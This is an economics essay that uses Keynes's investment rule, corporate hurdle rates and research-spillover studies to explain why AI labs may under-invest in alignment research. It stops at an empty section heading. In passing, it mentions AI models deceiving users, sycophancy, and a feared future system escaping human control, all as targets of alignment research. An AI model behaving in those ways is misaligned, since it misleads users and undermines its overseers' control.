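# Keynes's investment rule and under-investment in alignment research by AI labs

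## Keynes's rule and the kind of investment alignment research is

Keynes's investment rule describes how much firms invest. A firm considering a new machine or factory estimates the rate of return on it and invests if that rate is higher than the interest rate. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes called this rate of return the marginal efficiency of capital (MEC). He argued that firms as a whole keep investing until the MEC falls to the interest rate.

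AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, invest in both capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and alignment research, which aims to make them reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Many people in the field think the labs spend too little on alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the labs themselves, says that investments in AI capabilities "continue to outpace safety efforts". (Safety is a wider category than alignment and also includes, for example, defences against misuse of AI.) Keynes's rule offers one possible explanation. Alignment research may earn a lab a lower return than the lab demands of its projects, so the lab turns it down.

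### The marginal efficiency of capital

Keynes defined the MEC using two quantities, the prospective yield and the supply price of a capital asset. An investor who buys the asset gains the right to the returns expected from selling its output over its life, after deducting running expenses. Keynes called this series of annual returns the prospective yield and wrote it Q₁, Q₂, … Qₙ. The supply price is the lowest price at which a manufacturer would produce one more unit of the asset. It can differ from the market price of an existing asset. For example, a ship may sell cheaply at a bankruptcy sale, but a shipyard would not build another at that price.

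The MEC is the rate of discount that makes the present value of the prospective yield equal to the supply price. If C is the supply price, it is the m that solves

C = Q₁/(1+m) + Q₂/(1+m)² + … + Qₙ/(1+m)ⁿ

Finance textbooks call m the internal rate of return when C is the cost of a single project. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and brings in $600 at the end of each year for two years. (The numbers in this and all later worked examples are invented.) The machine's MEC is 13.1%, the rate that makes the two payments worth $1,000 today.

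Investment continues until the MEC falls to the interest rate, and Keynes gave two reasons why the MEC falls as investment grows. More orders raise the cost of making the asset, which usually matters more in the short run. Over a longer period, the growing stock of machines produces more goods, which sell for less, so the prospective yield falls. If heavy ordering pushes the price of the machine in the example up to $1,050, its MEC falls to 9.4%. If the yield then drops to $570 a year as well, the MEC is 5.7%. With interest at 8%, firms would still order machines after the price rise but would stop before the yield had fallen all the way to $570. Keynes borrowed an illustration from the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who imagined a hat-making trade that would keep a few indispensable machines even with interest at 20%, and would use progressively more at 10%, 6% and 3%.

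Keynes added up such schedules for every type of asset to get a demand curve for investment in the whole economy. Eatwell (2018), in *Marginal Efficiency of Capital*, counts this step among the failings of Keynes's book, but a lab deciding on one project does not need the economy-wide curve.

The MEC depends on what investors expect, and Keynes thought the most important confusion about the idea came from overlooking this. It is the return they expect from a newly produced asset at today's cost, rather than what an existing asset has earned on its original cost, so a change in outlook can move it even when current earnings stay the same. For example, equipment built today will eventually compete with equipment built later, perhaps by a better method, whose owners will accept a lower price for its output. If investors foresee this, or merely think it possible, the MEC of equipment built today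 is lower.

Keynes acknowledged that the American economist Irving Fisher had already defined the same measure, which Fisher called the "rate of return over cost", in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). Keynes wrote that Fisher used it "in the same sense and for precisely the same purpose" as his own term. Fisher always compared two options. In his example, a landowner chooses between farming and forestry. Switching from farming to forestry means giving up income in the early years for more income later, at a rate of return of about 4.2%. If the landowner can lend money at 4.5%, forestry is the worse choice. Fisher wrote that the rate of return over cost must exceed the rate of interest to induce a change.

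### Interest rate, cost of capital and hurdle rate

Keynes compared the MEC with "the rate of interest", and modern firms rarely do quite that. Three different rates are in play.

The interest rate is what a lender earns on a loan. Keynes described it as the reward for parting with liquidity, which means giving up ready cash in exchange for a debt over a stated period. He insisted that it is different from the MEC, even though investment tends to bring the two together. The MEC governs the terms on which firms seek funds for new investment, while the interest rate governs the terms on which holders of money currently supply them, so an investor cannot work out one from the other.

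The cost of capital is the average return that a firm's lenders and shareholders require. Unless the firm's business carries no risk, this is higher than the interest rate on a safe loan, because lenders and shareholders want compensation for the chance of loss. Keynes similarly added premiums for risk to the pure interest rate. Gormsen and Huber's *Corporate Discount Rates* summarizes the textbook rule that a firm should take on any project whose expected return exceeds its cost of capital.

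The hurdle rate is the minimum return that a firm's managers demand of a project, and they can choose it freely. The economists Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber have collected about 7,000 observations of the rates that companies mention on conference calls with analysts, covering 3,000 firms in 20 countries. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), they found that hurdle rates are on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. They estimate that roughly 90% of large firms use such rates to make investment decisions. So a version of Keynes's rule that fits real companies replaces the interest rate with the hurdle rate. Under this version, managers can reject a project even if it offers more than investors require.

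Firms also apply the rule using net present value (NPV), the discounted value of a project's returns minus its cost. If a project costs money first and brings in money later, its NPV falls as the discount rate rises and reaches zero when that rate equals the MEC. Its NPV is therefore positive only when the discount rate is below the MEC, so the two tests lead to the same decision.

Keynes stated the rule both ways. The two versions give the same answer for a yes-or-no decision on one project. If a firm has to choose between two projects, the one with the higher MEC may have the lower NPV, because the MEC is a percentage and does not reflect how long the money keeps growing.

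### Two kinds of alignment research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This definition is broad enough to cover projects with very different economics.

Some alignment research makes today's product behave better. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported using Claude as an automated researcher on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and breaches of privacy. For each failure, Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model and tested the result. The new training closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score, depending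 on the failure.

Anthropic then tried the approach on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of the company's usual alignment training. Within 60 hours the automated researcher found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that rewarding models during training for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved their results on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour. A lab can use methods like these in a product it is about to sell.

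Other alignment research concerns failures that researchers expect only in later systems. The standard worry is that people, who can check much of what present models do, may be unable to check the work of a model much cleverer than they are. Since no such model was available to experiment on, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used a weak model in place of the human supervisor to train a stronger one, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two the strong model recovered. A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as it could.

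Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel for another five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97. The best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). It brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. Anthropic suggested that this might reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested a single idea with a simple scoring method. The experiment had almost no immediate commercial return, and its main value is what it may contribute to supervising future models.

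Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws a similar distinction under different names in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He separates goal alignment, which is about whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, which is about whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He describes work on goal alignment as extremely relevant in practice, and says that when he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment research he generally means value alignment.

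Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) go further in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, arguing that the aims can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts is good for anyone who wants a reliable tool. But it also makes the model more competent, so a researcher who fears that some future system will escape human control may not welcome it unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

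Still, the boundary is blurred. Anthropic's alignment team describes its work as covering both the training of Claude and ways to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless. Research aimed at later systems can also be useful immediately. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Pachocki cites it as an advance in alignment that was also key to the first AI assistants. It earned the labs a great deal of money. Under Keynes's definition, though, the MEC of the next alignment project depends on what a lab now expects that project to bring in, so this past success does not settle it.

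### Late, uncertain and shared returns

Three features make alignment research, and above all the study of later systems, an awkward investment for a private firm.

Work on supervising a model more capable than its makers earns a return only once such a model exists and someone wants to rely on it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies are locked in a short-term race for market share, which weighs against safety work even where it would serve their own long-term interests. Keynes's point about new technique adds another reason to wait. If a lab expects automated researchers to do in a week, for the price of some computing, what now takes a team of specialists a year, then hiring the specialists today looks like a worse investment. The failure of Anthropic's method at production scale suggests that labs could not count on such automation in the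 spring of 2026, but under Keynes's rule the expectation alone lowers the MEC.

The gains from alignment research are also uncertain. A project may fail, or succeed against a danger that never arises. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that offers insurance against AI risks, notes that customers notice frequent small failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, so a lab that fixes them gains an advantage over its competitors. He therefore expects competition to produce a good deal of work on such failures. He does not expect the same for rare catastrophes, because work on preventing them does not give a lab a clear or reliable advantage. The value of that work is also hard to estimate, and Keynes doubted whether investors can calculate expected gains of this kind at all.

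Most of the benefit may also go to people other than the lab that paid for the research. Anthropic published the code from both experiments described above, so its competitors can use the methods for free. Economists call such a benefit a spillover. People who are not customers of any lab also benefit, without paying, if the research prevents an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of harm, observing that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source.

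Alignment projects differ in how late, uncertain and shared their returns are. Training that reduces sycophancy in a model due out next month brings quick, fairly predictable returns, and the lab itself captures a good part of them. If labs under-invest because returns are late, uncertain and shared, the shortfall should therefore be larger in research on future systems than in work on present ones.

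### A worked example

Suppose that an alignment project costs $100 million now and will be worth $400 million in year 8 to everyone together, the lab that paid for it included. There are no other costs or returns. The formula for the MEC then has a single term on its right-hand side:

100 = 400/(1+m)⁸

The benefit is four times the cost, so 1+m is the eighth root of 4, and m is 18.9%. This is the project's social MEC, because the $400 million includes the benefit to everyone. A profit-seeking lab would look at the private MEC, which is based only on the lab's own receipts and so depends on its capture share, the fraction of the total benefit it receives.

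This result depends heavily on the delay. If the same $400 million arrived in year 4, the social MEC would be 41.4%, and in year 12 it would be 12.2%. The NPV also depends on the required return. With the original delay, the $400 million is worth $187 million today at 10% a year, and the NPV is $87 million. At 20% it is worth $93 million, and the NPV is minus $7 million.

The two tests can also give different rankings when a lab has to choose between projects. A quick project that costs $100 million and returns $150 million after one year has an MEC of 50%, far above this project's 18.9%, but its NPV at 10% is only $36 million. Ranking by percentage return would put the quick project first, while ranking by NPV would put it second.

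### What would count as an explanation

A claim that labs under-invest in alignment research must specify which companies it covers and what level of investment they fall short of. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. It compares what each company would spend on safety to maximize its own profit with two benchmarks: the spending that would maximize the profit of the whole industry, and the spending that would maximize the welfare of everyone in the market. In the model, the competing firms generally spend more than is best for industry profit, while the supplier may spend too little by either benchmark because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates.

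Investment in alignment research can be judged against two benchmarks. The private benchmark is the interest of the lab's own investors, who lose if the lab turns down a project whose private return is above its cost of capital. The social benchmark is the interest of everyone, and labs fall short of it when they leave undone projects whose social return is above the cost of capital. With a cost of capital of 10%, the project in the example easily passes the social test. Under-investment, used without qualification, means a shortfall against the social benchmark. Labs spend more on capability research than on alignment research, but this does not establish a shortfall of either kind, since Keynes's rule does not require the two budgets to be equal.

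A lab's required return explains why it rejected a project only if a different required return would have changed the decision. Any rejection can be described in Keynes's terms, because every project a lab rejects has, in the lab's eyes, a return below the one it requires. Suppose the lab in the example would itself receive the whole $400 million. It would refuse the project if it required a 20% return and accept if it required 10%, so the required return explains the refusal. If the lab would receive only $90 million of the $400 million, it would get back less than it spent, and no positive required return would lead it to accept. The question is therefore whether AI labs are turning down alignment projects whose social return exceeds the cost of capital, and whether they would fund those projects if they required a lower return.

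## The view that high hurdle rates screen out alignment research

A lab that requires a very high return will turn down research that pays well but late. This is the most direct way to explain under-investment with Keynes's rule, because the lab may refuse a project even when it expects the project to succeed and expects to keep the whole benefit. For AI labs, the view is a hypothesis drawn from corporate finance. Economists have good evidence on the returns that large companies in general require, but whether it applies to AI labs is open to debate.

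### How a high required return counts against delay

In the example from the previous section, a project costs $100 million now and brings in $400 million in year 8. Suppose the lab is certain to receive the full $400 million. Whether the project passes then depends only on the lab's required return.

| Required return | Value today of $400 million in year 8 | NPV of the project | Year-8 receipts needed to break even | Longest wait at which $400 million breaks even |
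|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $270.7 million | $170.7 million | $148 million | 28.4 years |
| 15% | $130.8 million | $30.8 million | $306 million | 9.9 years |
| 25% | $67.1 million | −$32.9 million | $596 million | 6.2 years |

At 25%, the lab rejects a project that returns four times its cost because the return comes too late. If the same $400 million arrived in year 6, it would be worth $105 million today and the project would pass. The lab therefore refuses a gain of $300 million, yet it would accept a gain of $30 million from a project that costs $100 million and returns $130 million after a year, because that return is worth $104 million today.

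Even a small increase in the required return has a large effect on projects that take many years to pay off. If a lab raises its requirement from 10% to 13%, a project that pays off after one year has to bring in about 3% more to pass. A project that pays off after eight years has to bring in 24% more, and one that pays off after fifteen years has to bring in 50% more.

### Keynes's two kinds of risk

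Keynes added premiums to the pure interest rate to cover two kinds of risk. Borrower's risk is the entrepreneur's doubt about whether the venture will earn what he hopes. Lender's risk is the chance that the lender will not be repaid, either because the borrower escapes the debt or because the venture disappoints and the loan's security is too small. People who invest their own money face only borrower's risk.

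Keynes pointed out that the lender's and borrower's margins partly count the same risk twice. With invented figures, suppose the pure interest rate is 5%, a lender adds 6 points because an AI lab might fail, and the lab adds 9 points because it doubts the project. The required return is then 20%, although both margins largely cover the same possible failure. At that rate, the project in the example has an NPV of minus $7 million. If the lab had used its own money and required 14%, the NPV would have been $40 million.

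Keynes thought borrower's risk was in a sense a real cost to society, though better foresight and spreading money over many ventures can reduce it. But he called lender's risk "a pure addition to the cost of investment", which would vanish if the borrower and lender were the same person. So a society that could fund the project directly would have reason to accept a lower return than a lab that must raise the money from others.

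Two of Keynes's remarks weaken the argument when it is applied to AI labs. He noted that the hope of a very good outcome may reassure a borrower but not a lender, who gets back only the loan and the interest. Shareholders do gain from a very good outcome, so the double counting should affect a lab less if it raises money by selling shares. Keynes also thought that people underestimate both the borrower's and the lender's risk during a boom, so the margins investors ask for may be unusually thin while they are enthusiastic about AI.

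In a footnote to the same chapter, Keynes admitted that he had simplified by referring to a single interest rate. Strictly, returns at different dates should be discounted at different rates, and he thought it would not be hard to restate the rule to allow for this. A firm that applies one hurdle rate to every project ignores this refinement.

Ignoring it can matter a lot when the rate includes a margin for risk. A lab that discounts at 25% values the example at $67 million, the same as a lab that discounts at 5% and gives the project a one-in-four chance of success. For a project that pays off after one year, the same 25% rate is equivalent to an 84% chance of success. A lab with a single high rate therefore treats slow projects as much less likely to succeed than quick ones, even if it has no reason to. This suits some alignment research poorly, because an experiment on supervising stronger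 models may succeed or fail within months, even if the models it is meant for are years away. Most of the technical risk is then over early, but the high rate keeps reducing the value of the result for every year of the wait.

### The returns that companies require

Gormsen and Huber downloaded about 400,000 transcripts of companies' conference calls held from January 2002 to September 2021, and searched for paragraphs containing both a percentage and a term such as "hurdle rate" or "cost of capital". Research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs over about two and a half years, and at least two people read each one. They recorded a hurdle rate only if a manager explicitly stated the minimum return the firm required of its projects. They left out hopes, hypothetical figures and numbers suggested by outsiders. The published analysis uses 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 firms, and 2,673 statements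 of the cost of capital from 1,303 firms.

The software company Intuit is a typical entry. On a call in the first quarter of 2014, its managers put its hurdle rate at 15% and its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5%, which Gormsen and Huber recorded as 9.25%. Suppose a company with these rates considers the project in the example, but with the twelve-year wait that lowers the project's MEC to 12.2%. The project's NPV is $38 million at 9.25% and minus $25 million at 15%. If the project is no riskier than the rest of the business, the company's investors would gain from it, but the managers would reject it because of the hurdle rate.

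Some of Intuit's gap may come from how it accounts for costs. Across the whole sample, the average hurdle rate is 15.7% and the average cost of capital is 8.4%, a difference of more than 7 points. But many firms leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. When Gormsen and Huber could be certain that a firm had included all these costs, the hurdle rate averaged 11.5%, which gives the gap of about 3 points mentioned earlier. Gormsen and Huber estimate that the gap for American firms grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 points in 2020.

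A gap of this size would not block the project in the original example, which has an MEC of 18.9%. At the average cost of capital, a project that returns four times its cost passes if the money arrives within about 17 years. At a hurdle rate of 11.5%, the money has to arrive within about 13 years. Ordinary corporate hurdle rates would therefore block alignment projects with very long waits or smaller payoffs, but a lab would need an unusually high rate to reject the project in the example. About one in twenty of the recorded hurdle rates was above 27.5%, which is high enough to do so, although some of these include an allowance for head-office costs.

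Hurdle rates also respond slowly when capital becomes cheaper. Over periods of up to two years, Gormsen and Huber found no significant link between changes in a firm's cost of capital and changes in its hurdle rate. Over three to four years, a 1-point change in the cost of capital goes with a change of about 0.25 points in the hurdle rate. Over more than twelve years, the figure is about 0.6. Managers know their cost of capital has changed, since around 70% of firms report a different one after one or two years. In 2015, for example, the finance chief of the packaging company Ball said its cost of capital was now below 6%, while its hurdle rate had been 9% "for a long time".

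When a firm's hurdle rate is 1 percentage point higher, its investment rate over the following year is about 0.8 points lower. The investment rate is spending on buildings and equipment, net of depreciation, as a share of the existing stock. Gormsen and Huber compared each firm with itself at other times, and the result held when they allowed for the cost of capital, the firm's market value and analysts' profit forecasts. This is still a correlation. AI labs also spend their research budgets largely on salaries and computing, but the relationship was similar when Gormsen and Huber counted intangible investment, which is closer to research. Across 211 actual projects, firms with a hurdle rate 1 point higher earned returns about 1.3 points higher, as one would expect if firms with high hurdle rates turn down their less profitable projects.

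These estimates combine quick and slow projects. In theory, the gap should do more harm to slow ones, and Gormsen and Huber derive a formula for how much. It uses Tobin's Q, which is the market value of a firm's capital divided by the cost of replacing it. For a firm on a steady growth path, the same capital is worth less to managers who require more than the market does:

Adjusted Q = Tobin's Q / (1 + w × D)

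Here w is the firm's required return minus its cost of capital, and D is the duration of its cash flows, meaning the average wait for them, weighted by their present value. If w is 3 percentage points and D is 2 years, managers value the capital at about 6% less than the market does. If D is 20 years, the average Gormsen and Huber calculate for listed firms, they value it at about 38% less.

### Surveys of managers

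Economists noticed high hurdle rates long before the conference-call data. In the autumn of 1990, Poterba and Summers asked the chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies, the largest in the United States, what returns they required (*A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, 1995). The average was 12.2% after inflation, well above the average return to shareholders and even further above the return on debt. With long-term inflation expectations then at around 5%, this is equivalent to nearly 18% before adjusting for inflation. The chief executives also believed that their firms had shorter time horizons than their main competitors in Europe and, especially, Asia.

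Later surveys found a smaller gap. The magazine CFO (2017) reported that the 306 finance executives it surveyed with Duke University had a median hurdle rate of 12%, compared with a median cost of capital of 9.8%.

The most recent survey gives the view less support. According to *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (Association for Financial Professionals, 2026), 62% of organizations use their calculated cost of capital as their standard hurdle rate, and only 38% set the hurdle higher. Many prefer to account for risk in their forecasts: 63% of respondents work through pessimistic scenarios and 52% build a cushion into their projections, while 48% raise the hurdle rate. One finance leader said new products tend to carry higher hurdle rates, which would count against unfamiliar research, but another said their organization keeps the rate steady for research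 and development.

If an AI lab follows the majority in this survey, its hurdle rate equals its cost of capital, so the hurdle rate can be an obstacle only if the cost of capital is high.

### Venture investors and the labs they fund

A lab that depends on venture capital may have a high cost of capital. Venture capital funds buy shares in young, risky companies and hope to sell them at a large profit. In a survey of venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016, those who set a minimum internal rate of return required 31% on average. Investors in early-stage companies required 33%, and investors in later-stage companies 29%. Private equity investors, who generally buy more established businesses, have reported requiring 20 to 25%.

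If a lab required a 31% annual return on its own projects, the $400 million in the example would be worth only $46 million today. The project would have to bring in $867 million in year 8 to meet that hurdle rate.

Venture investors also have limited time. A fund typically lasts ten years, with up to three years of extensions, so a fund that is already a few years old when it buys shares in a lab may have to sell them before year 8 of the project. Selling early does not matter if the buyer pays for the returns still to come, but the buyer would have to look that far ahead, and few venture investors do. In the same survey, 20% of the firms made no financial forecasts for the companies they invested in, and only 3% forecast seven years or more ahead.

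The 31% figure probably exaggerates the return that venture investors expect on average. They may calculate it assuming the company succeeds, and they reported that fewer than 30% of their companies met their projections. An investor who earns 31% a year for eight years if a company succeeds, but has an even chance of losing everything, has an expected return of about 20% a year. That lower figure is the right comparison for an alignment project's expected return, and it would still narrowly rule out the example.

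A lab's managers also need not require the same return from each project that investors require from the whole company, because some projects are less risky investments than the company itself. And the largest labs are no longer the kind of young company that most venture funds back, so their cost of capital is probably lower than the survey suggests.

A high cost of capital, unlike a hurdle rate set above it, does not put a lab at odds with its investors. If they require 25%, a lab that refuses a project returning 18.9% is doing what they want, so there is no shortfall against the private benchmark, though there may be one against the social benchmark. On Keynes's account, a real chance that the project will fail is a cost to everyone and justifies requiring a higher return. The part of the required return that counts the same risk twice, or that compensates investors for the risk of being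 cheated, is no reason for society to forgo the research.

### Whether the evidence carries over to AI labs

The firms in Gormsen and Huber's data are large, listed, and able to raise money more easily than most. AI labs differ from them in ways that could make the gap larger or smaller.

Gormsen and Huber found that gaps are larger at riskier firms and at firms that have trouble raising money. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan, for example, explained in 2016 that it wanted to pay for its projects and dividends out of its own cash flow. This limited its capital, and it set its hurdle rate at 15%. A lab that cannot raise all the money it could use might do the same. Uncertainty matters most when a firm cannot undo an investment, because it may then do better to wait and learn more. Managers can allow for this by requiring a higher return. This reasoning applies to an alignment project if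 the lab could not recover the money spent and expects the same work to become cheaper soon.

Competition, by contrast, pushes hurdle rates toward the cost of capital. Firms with little market power have smaller gaps between the two, and Gormsen and Huber suggest that such firms are less able to pass up profitable projects. If AI companies are in the race for market share that Trout describes, they should face the same pressure.

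The reasons managers give for high hurdle rates also apply less well to a young private lab. Of the firms that explained on a call why their hurdle rate was above their cost of capital, or why they had not lowered it, 59% said a high rate helps create value. Gormsen and Huber take this as a sign that managers want to look disciplined to investors. A lab with a few large shareholders, who can question its managers in private, has less need to prove its discipline. Slow adjustment of hurdle rates accounts for more than half of the growth in the American gap since 2002, but a new company has no old rate to leave unchanged. The corporate evidence makes a gap of a few points at an AI lab plausible, but only weakly supports one of 10 or 15 points.

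### Slow capability research

A high hurdle rate applies to capability research too. A capability project that costs $100 million and returns $400 million in year 8 fails a 25% hurdle rate for the same reason as the alignment project. High hurdle rates therefore explain why a lab would neglect slow research of any kind, but they explain a shortage of alignment research in particular only to the extent that it pays off later than capability research.

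Arguably, it often does. Many capability projects improve products along the way and so earn money before they are finished. Suppose a capability project also costs $100 million and brings in $400 million over eight years, but in equal payments of $50 million a year. At 25% these payments are worth $166 million today, and the project passes comfortably, with an MEC of about 48%. Research on supervising a future system is more likely to offer a single distant payment, which at 25% is worth much less today than the same total paid steadily.

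A lab with a high required return would probably still fund alignment work that pays off quickly, such as training against sycophancy. It would neglect both the alignment of much later systems and capability ideas that are many years from a product. If the lab funds distant capability ideas but refuses alignment projects that are just as valuable and no slower or riskier, its general hurdle rate cannot be the reason.

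A lab could set a higher rate for alignment research than for capability research. Most firms use a single rate, but Gormsen and Huber found that some of the largest energy companies have applied lower rates to their greener divisions, such as renewable energy, since 2016. A lab would need a reason to set a higher rate for alignment, and late returns would not be one, because a single rate already makes slow projects harder to justify.

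## The view that most of the benefit goes to others

A lab that requires only a modest return may still refuse valuable alignment research if most of the benefit goes to other people. Under Keynes's rule, an investor counts only the returns it expects to receive itself. On this view, labs under-invest because their prospective yield is too low, rather than because the rate they compare it with is too high.

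If most of the benefit of alignment research goes to others, that could explain why labs neglect it in particular, which a high hurdle rate does not explain well. Suppose a capability project and an alignment project are equally slow, risky and valuable to society. A lab will prefer the capability project if it expects to keep more of the benefit. The rest of the benefit of alignment research may go to other companies that use the results, or to the public, which is spared an accident.

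### The capture share

If a project costs C now and produces a total benefit B in year T, and the lab's capture share is s, the lab's MEC is the m that solves

C = sB/(1+m)ᵀ

In the running example, the project costs $100 million and yields a benefit of $400 million in year 8, so the social MEC is 18.9%. If the lab receives a share s of the benefit, its own MEC is m, where 1+m is the eighth root of 4s. If s is 40%, the lab receives $160 million and its MEC is about 6%. If s is 20%, it receives $80 million and its MEC is about minus 2.8%, so the project fails Keynes's rule at every positive interest rate.

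The lab needs a larger share if it requires a higher return or has to wait longer. The table gives the smallest share of the $400 million at which the lab breaks even.

| Required return | Benefit arrives in year 4 | Benefit arrives in year 8 | Benefit arrives in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| 10% | 37% | 54% | 78% |
| 15% | 44% | 76% | More than 100% |

A low capture share and a high required return therefore reinforce each other. A lab that expects to keep 40% of the benefit in year 8 would accept the project at a required return of 5% but refuse it at 10%. A lab that expects to keep 20% would refuse it in every case shown.

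A low capture share also rules out quick projects, most of which would pass a high hurdle rate. A project that costs $100 million and returns $150 million after a year easily passes a 25% hurdle rate if the lab keeps the whole return. If the lab keeps only 60%, it gets back $90 million and loses $10 million.

### Knowledge that other companies can use

The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained around 1960 why companies spend too little on research that others can use. Nelson's 1959 paper dealt with basic research, which is often useful in many fields. A company that sells in only one of those fields profits only there. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's view that a company with a broad technological base is likely to find a use for whatever its research turns up. One of Nelson's examples was Du Pont, which paid the chemist Wallace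 Carothers to study a new class of molecules with no product in mind. Du Pont expected that it would probably benefit from any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry, and the work led to nylon.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which costs little to copy. Society gains most from existing information if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Selling it is also difficult, because the first buyer can pass it on for almost nothing. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow thought patents could solve only part of the problem, because using information in production reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next employer.

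Arrow expected the difficulty to be greatest when information is useful mainly for further research. Suppose elaborate tests show that a certain metal withstands high heat. A patent holder might collect a fee from everyone who uses the metal for that reason. But the discovery may also prompt another inventor to test chemically related metals, and a patent law that made this inventor pay would be impossibly complicated. Arrow concluded that basic research is especially unlikely to be profitable because its results are useful only for other research. Work on supervising models that do not yet exist fits this description closely.

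Even an inventor with a perfect patent does not always capture the whole benefit. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that competing firms make a product for $60 and sell 40 units at that price, and that each $1 off the price sells one more unit. An invention that cuts the cost to $50 lets its owner charge a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $60, and the inventor receives the whole gain of $400. If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable royalty is $45, and the price falls to $55. The inventor earns $2,025 and customers gain about $212, so the inventor's share is 90%. Arrow tentatively took this as a reason to expect a bias against major inventions.

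In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of what he had written in both papers. But he had come to think that "market failure" was a one-sided explanation of why universities and governments do research, because they have their own traditions and motives and do not exist merely to fill a gap that companies leave. A low capture share can therefore explain why AI labs do little of some kinds of research without proving that society does too little, since universities and public laboratories may do enough of it. They cannot easily replace an AI lab, though, when the research needs the lab's unreleased models or production training system, as Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 did.

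### Measured private and social returns

Economists have since tried to measure how much of the benefit of research goes to other companies. This is difficult mainly because one firm's research can help or harm another. A firm working on similar technology can learn from it, while a firm selling similar products may lose customers. If the harm outweighed the help, companies might do too much research rather than too little.

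Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used data on American firms to estimate separately the gains from shared knowledge and the losses from rivalry. They found that the gains were much larger, and estimated that the social return to research and development was at least twice the private return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample from 705 firms to 1,985.

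Both studies measure how close each pair of firms is in technology and how close it is in products. Lucking and colleagues sorted each firm's patents into 426 technology classes and calculated how similarly each pair's patents were spread across them. If one firm has half its patents in each of two classes and another has all its patents in the first, their closeness is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second firm's past research then counts at 71% of its value in the pool of knowledge the first firm can learn from. Lucking and colleagues measured closeness in products the same way, using each firm's sales by industry over the previous five years. Many pairs are close in one respect and distant in the other, so the two effects can be estimated separately.

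Another problem is that firms in the same field might all do more research and become more productive for some unrelated reason, such as a surge in demand. Lucking and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state research tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others, depending partly on the states where their inventors work.

They estimate that an extra dollar of research earns a return of 14% for the firm that spends it and 58% for society, though they describe this welfare calculation as rough. Dividing 14 by 58 suggests that the firm captures about 24% of the benefit. At that share, the lab in the example would get about $97 million of the $400 million benefit, slightly less than it spent. The share is only approximate, because some of a firm's private return may be sales taken from competitors, which are not a gain to society.

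These figures cover research of every kind at listed American companies and don't draw on any AI lab's accounts. Spillovers between AI labs may well be larger than average, because the labs work on much the same technology. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research brings lower social returns because more of these firms work in technological niches, where their research overlaps less with other firms' work.

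Capability research also benefits others, so an average capture share of 24% would explain why labs do too little research of both kinds, but not why they favour capability research. To explain that, labs would have to capture a smaller share of the benefit from alignment research. Rivalry is one reason to think they do. A more capable model takes customers from competitors, which adds to the lab's private return even though society does not gain from the switch. Alignment work on today's products can also win customers, but Trout's argument about rare catastrophes implies that work to prevent them wins few. Publication is another reason, if labs publish alignment methods more readily than capability methods.

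Akcigit and colleagues found a similar imbalance between basic and applied research. They fitted a model of the economy to French firms' research spending between 2000 and 2006, using the fact that firms active in more industries spend a larger share of their research budgets on basic research. They estimated that firms ignore 68% of the benefit that their basic research brings to other industries. In the model, the total amount of research is close to the best level, and the loss comes from firms doing too little basic research and too much applied research.

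A tax credit for all private research does little good in this model because it encourages still more applied research. The best policy would subsidize basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%. If AI labs resemble these firms, they could be spending about the right amount on research in total but too little on the alignment of later systems, and a general subsidy for AI research would not fix this.

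### Harm for which a lab would not pay

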